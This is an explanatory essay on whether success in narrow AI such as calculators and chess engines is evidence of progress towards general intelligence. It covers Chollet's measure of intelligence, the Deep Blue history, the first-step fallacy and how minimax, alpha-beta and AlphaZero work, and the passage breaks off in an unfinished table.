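# Can progress in narrow AI be extrapolated to general intelligence? Calculators, chess programs and survival in real environments

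## Narrow skill, general intelligence and the old hope for chess

People build or train a narrow artificial intelligence (AI) system for one task or a small fixed set of tasks, and it stays narrow however well it does them. General intelligence is the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, including ones nobody prepared the system for. Narrow systems came first and some of them improved very fast, which raises the question of whether their progress is evidence about the path to general intelligence.

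A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than any person, but nobody considers it a step towards a mind. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) gives the rote arithmetic of accounting as an example of work outside the abilities that people have considered central to human intelligence. A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves, usually by searching ahead and scoring the positions it reaches. It also beats people at one thing and can do nothing else, but for decades serious researchers treated chess programs as a step towards a mind.

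In a 2014 passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that bats interpret sonar better than people do, calculators outperform people in arithmetic, and chess programs beat people at chess. Described this way, the calculator and the chess program differ little. Either people overrated chess programs, or arithmetic and chess differ in some way that justified treating the two machines differently.

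### Skill, generality and robustness

Skill is how well a system performs a given task, regardless of how it gained the ability. A calculator has nearly perfect skill at multiplication, and it would have the same skill if it had learned to multiply from examples.

General intelligence is harder to define. In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed some 70 definitions into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) points out that this definition combines skill at achieving goals with the generality and adaptation needed to cope with a wide range of environments. Coping with such a range implies that the system must be able to learn tasks it did not know about in advance.

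Chilson and Schwitzgebel, two philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, use a similar definition and conclude that general intelligence comes in degrees, because even a very simple goal-seeking system succeeds in some environments and nothing finite succeeds at every goal in every environment. People have it to a considerable degree, but they do badly in the deep sea or interstellar space and can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that nobody has a principled way to weight all those goals and environments into one number. If they are right, the vertical axis on a graph of machine intelligence over time has no agreed meaning. They still think a chess machine is narrower than a person by almost any plausible measure. The best chess program cannot find its way to city hall, just as a self-driving car cannot submit a legal chess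 move even with the board in view of its camera.

Robustness means maintaining performance when inputs or conditions differ from those the system was built or trained on. It is separate from breadth, since a system might handle a hundred kinds of task and still fail as soon as conditions change. Robust generality means competence across many kinds of task that persists in changed conditions without human repair.

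Chollet, who was a researcher at Google when he wrote his paper, offers a finer scale for this. He starts from generalization, which he describes informally as the ability to handle situations that differ from those encountered before. He separates system-centric generalization, which covers whatever is new to the system, from developer-aware generalization, which covers only what is new to both the system and its developers. For example, a chess program may handle a new position because its programmers already knew how to handle positions of that sort and wrote their knowledge into the code. This counts as system-centric generalization but not as developer-aware generalization.

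He then distinguishes four degrees of generalization, the lowest of which is none at all. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by running through every possible continuation meets no uncertainty, so Chollet declines to say that it "generalizes" to all board positions. He says the same of a sorting procedure proved correct for every list. By this reasoning, a calculator doesn't generalize either when it multiplies two numbers that nobody has multiplied before.

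Local generalization comes next. It is the ability to handle new cases from a familiar source, given plenty of examples. Chollet's example is an image classifier that trains on many labelled pictures of cats and dogs and then sorts new ones. Broad generalization covers a whole category of related tasks and environments without further human help, including situations the system's makers could not have foreseen. His example is a robot that can walk into an unknown kitchen and make a cup of coffee, a test he credits to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In 2019 he judged that even the most advanced AI systems arguably fell short of broad generalization. Extreme generalization is the ability to take on entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before. Chollet could give only biological examples of it, namely humans and possibly some other intelligent species.

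Chollet uses "robustness" for the local degree only and calls the broad degree "flexibility". In his terms, a classifier that copes with new photographs of the usual kind is robust, even if it would fail on pencil sketches or on photographs taken at night. It would not be robust in the wider sense given above, which is the sense that matters once a system has to work in places its makers do not control.

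Chollet reads the history of AI as a slow climb up this scale, from hand-written symbolic programs that largely did not generalize to machine-learning systems that generalize locally. But he adds that tests of skill at a single task, which worked well enough for the lower degrees, do not measure the higher ones, so chess scores can rise steadily without any movement up the scale.

### Why researchers chose chess

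The founders of the field chose chess because they hoped it would lead to progress on more important problems. Claude Shannon, the Bell Telephone Laboratories mathematician who founded information theory, conceded in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that the problem was "perhaps of no practical importance", but he hoped that a solution would act as a wedge for attacking more significant ones. His examples, all of which he thought possible in the immediate future, included designing electrical filters and switching circuits, routing telephone calls, translating between languages, making strategic decisions in simplified military operations, orchestrating a melody and carrying out logical deductions.

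Shannon also had an answer to the calculator puzzle. He argued that the machines he had in mind differed from ordinary numerical computers in three ways. They worked on chess positions, circuits or words rather than numbers. Their procedure involved general principles, "something of the nature of judgement", and a lot of trial and error, instead of the strict, unalterable process of arithmetic. And their answers ranged in quality from best to worst, while a sum is either right or wrong. These differences are a respectable reason to take chess more seriously than long division, but they concern the kind of problem and don't show whether a machine that solves one such problem will be any help with the next.

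Shannon chose to start with chess partly for practical reasons. The moves and the goal are sharply defined, the game's discrete structure suits a digital computer, and the problem is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. He estimated that a typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves a side gives around 10^120 lines of play. A machine cannot check them all, as it could in tic-tac-toe. To play well, it has to choose moves with incomplete knowledge, as a person does.

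For contrast, Shannon mentioned a device that the Spanish engineer Torres y Quevedo had built decades earlier, which played king and rook against a lone king and always forced checkmate. Shannon called this problem relatively simple because explicit rules are enough to play that ending. The machine was closer to a calculator than to a program that plays full games of chess.

Shannon's remaining reason was philosophical. People generally believed that skilful chess required thinking, so a machine that played it well would force them either to admit that mechanized thinking was possible or to narrow what they meant by "thinking".

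Alan Turing was more guarded about where chess might lead. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (Prost, 2012) reproduces some of the questions he posed in 1953. He first asked whether a machine could obey the rules of chess, and then whether it could improve its play from game to game by learning from experience. He also asked whether a machine could answer questions so that nobody could tell its answers from a person's, and whether it could have feelings. He expected readers to be ready to ask these last questions, but described them as unconnected with chess.

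Others made bolder predictions, at least about the game itself. In the late 1950s three AI pioneers, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, wrote a chess program called NSS after their initials. In 1957 Simon forecast that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page.

The best-known explanation of why AI researchers studied chess compares it to the fruit fly, *Drosophila*, on which geneticists did much of their early work. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, is often credited with the comparison. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, McCarthy (1989) wrote that, as best he could recall, he owed it to the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who may have used it in the mid-1960s against physicists annoyed at losing computer time to a chess match. McCarthy explained the reasoning by imagining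 somebody telling the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan in 1910 that he should study elephants because they are far more useful than fruit flies. Morgan could have replied that fruit flies breed a new generation within two weeks, that thousands of them fit in a bottle, and that they are cheap to feed. Chess was likewise convenient to experiment on, and a stronger program was worth having only as far as it taught researchers something about intelligence in general.

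By that standard, McCarthy thought the project was going badly. He told a computer chess audience that most people in the field were either sportsmen or makers of commercial chess machines, and that neither group had much interest in publishing how its programs got their results. In a later book review, hosted on the SWI-Prolog website, he wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if, starting in 1910, geneticists had spent their efforts breeding racing fruit flies. That would have produced some science, but mainly very fast flies.

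Enthusiasm for computer chess had cooled elsewhere too. *The Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence Research*, a 1991 conference paper, lists McCarthy, Newell, Shannon, Simon and Turing among those who had put significant effort into the field. It adds that the wider AI community seemed to have little appreciation for computer chess, partly because brute force had turned out to work.

### Hofstadter's guess and Deep Blue

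In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a popular book about minds, mathematics and self-reference, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether chess programs would ever be able to beat anyone. He guessed that a program might do so only if it had general intelligence, and that it would then be as temperamental as a person. It might decline a game because it was bored and would rather talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* and says that it seemed far-fetched to him even at the time.

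The test came from Deep Blue, an IBM chess computer that relied on very fast search. In 1996 it won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, under standard tournament conditions, though Kasparov took the match 4–2. In May 1997 it won the rematch. Winning one match doesn't quite show that a program can beat anyone, and Prost notes that Vladimir Kramnik, another champion, still drew a match against the program Deep Fritz in 2002. But this is only a weak defence of Hofstadter's claim. Kasparov later wrote that the short period of real competition between people and machines ended soon after his defeat, and that a chess app on a phone can now be stronger than Deep Blue was.

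The guess was badly wrong. Davis, writing after the match that Kasparov won, already considered it thoroughly disproved. Deep Blue could not talk about poetry, or even answer elementary questions about chess, such as what checkmate is or whether a bishop now on a black square will ever stand on a white one. It could only produce extraordinarily good moves. McCarthy had made a similar observation about MYCIN, a medical program that diagnosed bacterial infections proficiently but had no notion of what a bacterium, a doctor or a hospital is.

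Davis nonetheless thought that Hofstadter had been right about a deeper point, the power of abstraction, which Davis took to be the real theme of Hofstadter's book. In 1996 Kasparov used this power to step back from the game, work out where the machine was weak and exploit it. Davis allowed that a later machine might overcome even that advantage in chess, but argued that a reasoner who can abstract would still be far more adaptable than one who cannot. Deep Blue's victory in the rematch bore out his concession about chess. It is no evidence against his claim about adaptability, because the match only required Deep Blue to adapt to new chess positions.

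Hofstadter came to regard the achievement as irrelevant. In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he grants that Deep Blue plays very good chess but denies that this tells anyone how people play it. Most people seem to have taken Shannon's second option and narrowed their idea of thinking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, citing Bostrom, describe how chess mastery, once seen as a pinnacle of human intellect, came to be seen as an insufficient sign of intelligence after machines achieved it.

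### Methods, rates and links between skills

The old hopes for chess rested on different inferences, and Deep Blue's success did not settle all of them.

Shannon expected that techniques that worked for chess, or their descendants, would go on to work for translation or circuit design. The fruit-fly comparison rests on a similar expectation that scientific understanding gained from chess would carry over to other problems. Deep Blue's narrowness doesn't refute Shannon's expectation, because a technique can be useful for problems that the particular program using it can't handle.

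Chess programs improved for decades, so another possible inference is that machine ability in general will keep climbing in a similar way. McCarthy invited philosophers who thought machine intelligence impossible to consider the "gradual and sometimes not so gradual climb" of the chess programs. He suggested that the best of them might beat the world champion in 1992, which was five years too early. Simon had predicted that it would take ten years, and it took forty. Both men were forecasting chess alone, where everyone agrees on what winning is. Forecasting general intelligence from the same record would also require a reason to think that it rises with chess skill.

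Hofstadter guessed that only a system with general intelligence could play chess at the very highest level, and Deep Blue is a clear counterexample. Weaker links between skill at one task and skill at others could still exist. Training a system on one task might improve it at another, which researchers call transfer, or the systems that do best on one test might also tend to do well on many others.

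## When success at one task is evidence of general ability

Hofstadter's guess, like much of the older hope for chess, rests on an inference that fits in three lines:

1. The program plays chess as well as the best people do.
2. Nothing can play chess that well without general abilities such as planning, abstraction and learning.
3. Therefore the program has general abilities.

The reasoning is valid, but Deep Blue showed that the second premise is false. People still make the same inference about other tasks, so it matters why the premise seemed plausible.

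Allen Newell, who had worked on the NSS program, wrote in 1973 that psychological studies showed chess to involve reasoning, search, planning, complex perception and memory, and several kinds of learning. Chollet quotes him and agrees that chess involves all these things in humans. People can use their general abilities to learn chess, but it doesn't follow that building a machine to play chess will produce those abilities. The machine may reach equally good moves by shortcuts that have little to do with how people think.

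### Where the skill came from

Chollet argues that playing chess well is fair evidence of general ability in people because nobody is born knowing how to play. A good player must have learned the game, using abilities that could have gone into learning many other things. A program's skill may instead come from engineers who studied the problem, worked out a solution and wrote it down as code, in which case the general intelligence involved is theirs. Chollet compares the finished program to the ink and paper of a written proof, which do not become intelligent by having a theorem on them.

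Chollet uses this distinction to defend critics who seem to change their standard for intelligence whenever a computer meets it. The writer Pamela McCorduck complained that every time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics said it wasn't thinking. Chollet replies that this complaint confuses the process of intelligence, which took place in the researchers, with the product they made. In his view, skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range.

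Intelligence tests have the same problem when machines take them. Their designers assume that test-takers haven't practised, but a programmer can study the questions, work out a general solution and write it into a program. Thomas Evans did much the same in the 1960s with ANALOGY, a program that solved the geometric puzzles found in such tests. Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the point to current language models, some of which score above the human average. They argue that solving such puzzles at best correlates with some wider capacity in humans, and that nobody should assume the same correlation in machines. Even in humans, solving a puzzle is weaker evidence of general ability if the person has spent years practising that type.

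Chollet says that skill at one task may not be evidence of general ability even when a program learns the skill instead of receiving it from programmers. Developers can produce the skill by building in prior knowledge of the task, which he calls priors, or by supplying huge amounts of training data. Deep Blue is his example of a system made of priors.

His example of the other extreme is a lookup table that stores situations from a video game, each with a suitable response. It handles a new situation by finding the most similar stored one. Its ability to generalize is slight and fixed because it depends entirely on how the table measures similarity. But a developer who can generate unlimited examples could fill the table densely enough to master any video game. OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2, learned from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players,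 but it could play only a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

A high score does not show how much of the work a system's builders did or how much practice the system needed. Two systems with the same score might differ greatly in what they could learn next.

### Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

Chollet builds these considerations into a definition. The intelligence of a system is its efficiency at acquiring skills over some range of tasks, taking account of what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks required it to go beyond that experience. In simplified form, his measure is:

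intelligence = average over tasks of [ value × skill × difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ]

"Value" is the importance somebody places on doing the task well. "Skill" is the level the system must reach, and the full formula also allows for the chance that training fails to get it there. The remaining terms come from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a program by the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

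The solution to a task is the shortest program that does it well enough. The priors are the fraction of that solution the system has before training. They are near zero for a system that starts with nothing relevant and near one for a system that starts with the answer. Experience is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives at each training step, added up over all the steps. If a fast learner absorbs everything useful in ten steps and a slow learner needs a hundred, the measure counts only ten steps for the fast learner and all hundred for the slow one, even if both complete the full training.

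Difficulty here means generalization difficulty, the fraction of the solution that someone would still have to write if they already had the untrained system and the shortest program that responds perfectly to the training situations. Chollet uses labelled points on a line to show how that shortest program can fail on a new case. The point –0.75 is labelled "false" and the point 0.15 is labelled "true". A very short rule, "true if the number is above zero", fits both, but it mislabels a third point, –0.1, whose label is "true". A longer program that stores the earlier points and copies the label of the nearest one gets the third point right, because –0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to –0.75.

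In an invented example, two learners reach the same skill at the same task, with value and skill both set to 1, difficulty at 0.5 and priors at 0.2. One needs experience of 0.3 and scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The other needs experience of 2.3 and scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 2.3) = 0.2. An ordinary skill test would rank them equal. Deep Blue would score close to zero for chess however well it played, because its programmers had built in nearly the whole solution and left almost no generalizing to do. A calculator would score close to zero for the same reason.

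Nobody can compute these quantities in general, and Chollet concedes that fully measuring a system's prior knowledge would usually be impractical. He recommends comparing systems that start from similar knowledge and seeing which one reaches a fixed level of skill with less experience. Neither the systems nor their developers should know about the tasks beforehand. He also says that he isn't offering the one true definition of intelligence.

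His definition leaves out something many people care about, which is the range of goals a machine can already reach. A machine that acquired a thousand different skills through extremely inefficient training would be quite general in that sense, but it would look poor on efficiency. An employer with a thousand known jobs might not mind, but the inefficiency would matter when a new job came up without any training data.

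### How far a win should shift the odds

A win at chess could be evidence of general abilities even if chess doesn't strictly require them. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a machine without general abilities would also win.

The following numbers are purely an illustration. Somebody meets an unfamiliar machine and gives a 10% chance that it is general and a 90% chance that it is special-purpose. They think a general machine would beat the world champion with probability 0.9 and a special-purpose machine with probability 0.05. The machine wins. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

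P(general | win) = (0.10 × 0.9) ÷ (0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.09 ÷ 0.135 ≈ 67%

Now they learn that special-purpose search wins just as often as a general machine would. The 0.05 becomes 0.9, and the answer becomes 0.09 ÷ 0.90, or 10%. The win has told them nothing about generality. An intermediate figure gives an intermediate answer:

| Chance that a special-purpose machine wins | Chance that the winner is general |
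|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67% |
| 0.30 | 25% |
| 0.90 | 10% |

An estimate of about 0.05 was reasonable for researchers in the 1960s, because no special-purpose machine had come close to beating a champion and the only strong players anyone had seen were people. Deep Blue's victory mattered mainly because it corrected that estimate.

The same arithmetic explains why Chollet wants tests that developers can't prepare for. Suppose somebody gives the machine the written rules of a game invented that morning, and by evening it plays decently. If a general machine would manage this 60% of the time and a special-purpose one 1% of the time, success raises the chance that the machine is general from 10% to about 87%. Even if the new game is much easier than chess, success at it is better evidence of generality because a special-purpose machine would rarely manage it.

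The example simplifies by treating generality as something a machine either has or lacks. It also assumes that people can estimate how well a special-purpose system would do at a task before anyone has built one for it, and the history of chess suggests that they are bad at this.

### The first-step fallacy

A more modest inference is that the winning program brings the field closer to general intelligence, not that the program is itself general. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists this inference among four fallacies that lead to overconfident predictions about AI. Mitchell notes that people hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, that IBM described its question-answering system Watson as a first step into a new era of computing, and that the language model GPT-3 was called a step towards general intelligence.

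The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel named the mistake the "first-step fallacy", and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up the term. In a passage Mitchell quotes, Dreyfus describes the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" towards AI since their first programs, so that even a trivial improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

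The monkey will never reach the moon by climbing, even though each taller tree brings it closer, and measuring the height of trees won't reveal this. Dreyfus thought the unexpected obstacle in AI was common sense, and Mitchell agrees that this has always been the difficulty. Strictly speaking, the fallacy is assuming that a continuum exists. Someone with independent reasons to think that one kind of progress leads to another commits no fallacy by calling an early success a step.

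Dreyfus began attacking AI in the 1960s, while teaching at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his colleague Papert (1968) replied fiercely in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Papert was answering earlier papers and doesn't mention the first-step fallacy by name, but several of his complaints bear on it. He objects that Dreyfus always asks yes-or-no questions, such as "Can computers play chess?" Some computers play chess to some degree, so Papert argues that a sensible discussion has to compare degrees of skill and kinds of machine. He also complains that Dreyfus treats the failure of one method as proof that no method could work, and draws conclusions about all digital computers from the tiny machines of the first decade.

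Dreyfus had claimed that the field was stagnating after early successes. Papert answers by comparing it to aviation. Early inventors built whole aeroplanes and flew them, while the engineers working on supersonic airliners in the 1960s each handled a specialized problem and could not have built an aeroplane alone. An outsider who counts only finished machines will mistake a maturing field for a stagnant one. Papert also reports that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while one of his papers was in press.

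Papert was right about chess. Programs kept improving, and better methods and faster machines overcame the obstacles that Dreyfus saw. Papert's reply is a good answer to anyone who treats today's failures as evidence of permanent limits. It gives much less support to the claim that success at chess will carry over to other tasks, because a finer scale for chess skill still measures only chess skill.

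GPT-3 is the hardest of Mitchell's examples to dismiss. OpenAI trained it to predict text, but it could attempt a new task without further training when given a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call few-shot learning. A critic of Mitchell can reasonably say that this was a step towards general intelligence, since few-shot learning is close to the ability that Chollet wants to measure. GPT-3's breadth made it a plausible step, unlike Deep Blue, which only played chess. The same critic can grant that people underestimate the gap between games like StarCraft, where a system can practise almost without limit, and tasks with little data. Mitchell was writing in mid-2021, and the critic's case is stronger now because the general-purpose models that followed GPT-3 handle many more kinds of work than it did.

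The futurist Ray Kurzweil offered a more direct defence of the continuum. In a 2005 passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, he predicted that narrow AI would "continue to become less narrow". Researchers would refine their methods, invent new ones and combine them into complex systems, which would cover broader domains and approach each problem in several ways. This explains how narrow systems could become general, and people can test it by checking whether systems are getting broader. A stronger chess engine is evidence for it only if the improvement also lets the engine do something besides play chess.

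A careful argument for general AI therefore needs two claims. The first is that machines can exceed human ability, which superhuman chess engines directly support for at least one task. The second is that AI systems are moving from single tasks towards many. Evidence for this second claim has to come from systems that do many things, not from more superhuman specialists.

### Other lessons from the same victory

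Nick Bostrom drew a different conclusion from chess in a 2014 passage that journalist Timothy Lee quotes in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. Bostrom wrote that one might have expected great chess to require abstract concepts, clever strategy, flexible plans and perhaps a model of the opponent's thinking, but a special-purpose algorithm turned out to be enough. He found it tempting to speculate that general reasoning, or some key ability involved in programming, might also be achieved with "some surprisingly simple algorithm".

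Chess programs play well without general intelligence, which shows that people overestimated what a difficult-looking task required. People may have made the same mistake about other abilities, such as mathematics and physics, which feel hard in some of the same ways. This argument is weak as it stands, because one such mistake doesn't show how many others there are, and Bostrom presented it as speculation.

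Lee thinks people drew the wrong lesson from chess. The game has simple, fixed rules and both players see the whole board, so better algorithms and more computing power can always make a program stronger. His student team wrote a program that beat their professor. It listed every four-move sequence, counted the value of the pieces at the end of each one and worked backwards. According to Understanding AI, most important work is different because it depends on knowledge. A physics student who has reached the frontier of her subject after 20 textbooks would not become superhuman by reading 200. For the same reason, Lee suspected that AI performance on many tasks would start to level off around the human level, at the limits of what people know.

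Beyond that frontier, progress takes trial and error in the physical world. Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials for a light-bulb filament, and looking further ahead would not have replaced those tests. When Lee raised this objection, Bostrom replied that a sufficiently intelligent designer might need fewer experiments. It could choose designs that tolerate uncertainty, just as Lego bricks click into place without anyone measuring them.

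Chess does differ from the real world, but less sharply than Lee claims. A reader commenting on his article pointed out that valuing a rook at five points isn't part of the rules of chess. People learned that rule of thumb from long experience, so even Lee's student program relied partly on knowledge. The reader added that AI systems had also learned to play StarCraft well, although its players can't see everything their opponents do. Lee also argued that knowledge of one field doesn't substitute for knowledge of another, so knowing French literature won't help a system design rockets. He concluded that the world would get many AI systems with different strengths. But even if knowledge doesn't substitute across fields, one model could learn both subjects.

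*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an essay from about 2014, argues that AI's successes at narrow tasks are a reason to doubt that general intelligence is feasible, although they are usually taken as evidence of progress towards it. Computers had won at chess without understanding and at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without general intelligence, and cars could navigate cluttered roads but do little else. Researchers had aimed at general intelligence since the 1950s but had made great progress only in narrow areas. Anyone who in 1956 had some confidence that general intelligence was feasible should therefore have become less confident.

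The essay includes a toy model of why specialized systems might be more powerful than balanced ones. Each system has separate scores for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and its power is the three multiplied together. A balanced system with scores of 10, 10 and 10 has a power of 1,000. One with 20, 20 and 5 has 2,000, and one with 100, 5 and 5 has 2,500. If all three take the same effort to build, a builder who wants power should choose the most lopsided. This result depends on the assumption of equal effort, which the essay defends only as possible.

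A commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* raised the good objection that humans specialize in hundreds or thousands of fields, including chemical engineering and programming, that evolution never prepared them for. This would be hard to explain if building a general learner and letting it specialize were a poor strategy. The essay's historical evidence is also out of date. Anyone who became less confident in general intelligence because only narrow systems existed should become more confident as broader ones appear, and language models are far broader than anything available in 2014.

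### Whether minds fall on one line

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the idea, implied by talk of "steps" towards general intelligence, that AI advances along a single path, including the usual sequence from narrow systems to human-level intelligence and then to superintelligence. They imagine somebody scoring a system on every type of mental task, weighting the scores and arriving at a general intelligence of 3.56. Such a score would be arbitrary, because another scheme, about as plausible, would give a very different number.

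Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that a single number for intelligence would correspond to anything real. Working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes extremely complex processing and seems to require intelligence. So do grasping things with five fingers, understanding speech and responding to emotional cues. They see no reason to think that these abilities and skill at verbal puzzles all express one underlying quantity. Leaving vision out would make the concept tidier but would exclude a large part of human thought.

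They expect AI to remain what they call "strange intelligence", with superhuman and subhuman abilities mixed in patterns unfamiliar in people. If they're right, we can't infer broad ability from an excellent result on one kind of task, or its absence from one ridiculous mistake. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

This is a strong argument against a single precise scale, but some systems can still be compared. If one system can do everything another can, at least as well, and many other things too, it is more general under any weighting that gives those other things some value. A program that played chess as well as Deep Blue and could also translate and navigate competently would be more general than Deep Blue. Comparison is harder when each system does well what the other does badly.

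Chollet also treats general intelligence as a spectrum tied to a chosen range of tasks, but he disagrees with Chilson and Schwitzgebel about the human standard, which they find arguably unprincipled. He thinks that measuring intelligence requires some range of tasks and that the range relevant to humans is the only one people can meaningfully assess at present. On his account, a score would measure how well a machine performs across that range and would not rank it among all possible minds.

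Proponents of the opposing view start by comparing species. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans learn a far wider range of subjects. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while people can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Humans did not evolve a separate instinct for engineering, law or space travel. Proponents conclude that humans have some central set of abilities that helps with all of these, probably because very different tasks share similar underlying problems. Sailing a ship and working at a forge look unrelated, but both involve planning in stages and correcting movements as they happen.

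Defenders of this view rely on the gap in ability between species, which is separate from the statistical evidence that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The comparison with chimpanzees makes it plausible that human skills have some common cause, but it doesn't identify the cause or show that machines must acquire their skills in the same way. The view doesn't depend on a perfect ranking of minds or on humans being able to solve everything, and it allows that a machine might have the central abilities but remain worse than people at most tasks.

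People still disagree about how much work different tasks have in common. A system that can drive a blue car needs almost nothing more to drive a red one, so success with the first is excellent evidence of success with the second. Playing perfect tic-tac-toe takes almost none of the work needed to recognize cats in photographs. Most pairs of tasks lie somewhere in between, and people can't reliably tell where just by looking at the tasks. Newell, for example, knew a great deal about both chess and human thought, but expected them to have far more in common than they did.

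## What is inside a calculator and a chess engine, and what carries over

Newell had to guess what a champion chess program would have in common with a thinking person, because no such program existed yet. Engineers have since built several kinds and published most of the details, so anyone can now separate what the builders supplied from what the program computed, and check which parts later appeared in systems that do other things.

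### Adding by a fixed procedure

An electronic adder works on binary numbers, which use only the digits 0 and 1. It moves from right to left, adding the two numbers' digits in each column and the carry from the column before. It writes 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even, and it carries 1 to the next column if the total is 2 or 3.

For example, 6 + 7 in binary is 110 + 111. The right-hand column adds up to 1, so the adder writes 1 and carries nothing. The middle column adds up to 2, so it writes 0 and carries 1. The left-hand column is 1 + 1 plus the carry, or 3, so it writes 1 and carries 1. The last carry goes at the front, and the answer is 1101, or 13. Many pocket calculators handle decimal digits one at a time, but they use the same kind of circuit.

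A calculator's builders wired in the entire procedure, and the machine works out only the digits of the answer. It never chooses between options or estimates anything, and it doesn't improve with use.

Calculators contributed to AI in one sense, because every computer that runs a chess engine or a language model contains many adding circuits. But a faster adder only makes programs run faster, and doesn't show us what they should do.

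### Looking ahead with minimax and alpha-beta

Nobody knows a procedure for playing perfect chess that would finish in a reasonable time. A traditional chess engine instead looks some moves ahead and scores each position it reaches, high if it favours White and low if it favours Black. It then works backwards using a method called minimax, which assumes that White will always choose the highest score available and Black the lowest.

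In this invented example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each:

| White's move | Scores after Black's replies | Score if Black replies well |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 8 | 3 |
| B | 2, 9, 6 | 2 |
| C | 6, 4, 7 | 4 |

White should play C. Move B could lead to the best score on the board, 9, but Black would never allow it.

Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer by scoring fewer positions. Suppose the engine looks at A first and finds that it guarantees White a score of 3. It then looks at Black's first reply to B, which scores 2. Black can hold White to 2 or less after B, whatever the other replies are worth, so the engine drops B without looking at them. It has to check all three replies to C because none of them scores below 3. It scores seven positions instead of nine. If it had started with C, it could have dropped both A and B after one reply each and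 scored only five. In a deeper tree, the engine keeps track of two numbers, alpha for the score White has already secured and beta for the score Black has secured, and it prunes for both sides. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) describes the pruned lines as ones that good play never reaches, because one of the players would choose a different move earlier.

The savings grow quickly with depth. With 30 legal moves in every position and a search four single moves deep, plain minimax scores 30^4 = 810,000 positions. Alpha-beta with the best possible ordering scores only 30² + 30² − 1 = 1,799. The best ordering isn't available before the search, so engines commonly approximate it by running a shallow search first and using its results to order the moves for a deeper one.

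Alpha-beta works for any game in which two players take turns and one player's gain is the other's loss, as long as somebody supplies the rules and a way to score unfinished games. In a chess engine, most of the knowledge about chess is in the scoring. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the scoring in Stockfish, an open-source engine that won a major computer championship in 2016. Its programmers wrote a long list of features, such as piece values, king safety, trapped pieces and pawn structure. They gave each feature a weight, partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning, and the engine added up the weighted features. Because this sum is misleading in the middle of an exchange of pieces, the engine first played out pending captures and checks. Stockfish also had a book of opening moves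 and a table with the perfect move for every position with six pieces or fewer.

Deep Blue had a very similar architecture, with much of it built into hardware. According to slides on its chess chip from the engineering conference Hot Chips, it had 30 computing nodes with 16 chess chips each, 480 in total, and examined 200 million positions a second on average. That is about 36 billion positions in a three-minute move. But the designers listed chip speed as secondary. They wanted the chip to include every evaluation term from the chess books and extra terms for every known weakness of computer players, and they left connections for adding hardware if new weaknesses appeared.

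Deep Blue's builders supplied the rules, the search method and a large amount of human chess knowledge. The machine calculated which move led to the best score in each position. The search method would have worked for other games, but the chess knowledge, which took much of the builders' effort, would not have.

### AlphaZero

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind replaced nearly all the hand-built parts with learned ones. Its program AlphaZero uses a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable settings, in place of the scoring formula. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move, which is roughly a guess at how good the move will look after a search. It also outputs a value between −1 and +1 that predicts the result of the game. The settings are random at first, so both outputs start out worthless.

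AlphaZero also replaces alpha-beta with Monte Carlo tree search. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) explains the general method, which runs many simulated games, spends more of them on promising lines and then plays the move it has explored most. In the classic version, each simulation plays on quickly to the end of the game. AlphaZero instead stops at a position it has not yet examined and uses the network's value for it. It then updates the average value of every move on the path to that position.

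At each step of a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest total of:

Q + C × P × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + N)

Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the network gave it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. "Total visits" is the sum of N over all the moves in that position. C sets how much the search explores, and it grows slowly as visits accumulate. The second part of the formula is a bonus for moves with a high P but few visits.

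Here is an invented position after 16 visits, with C at 1.25:

| Move | Q | P | N | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
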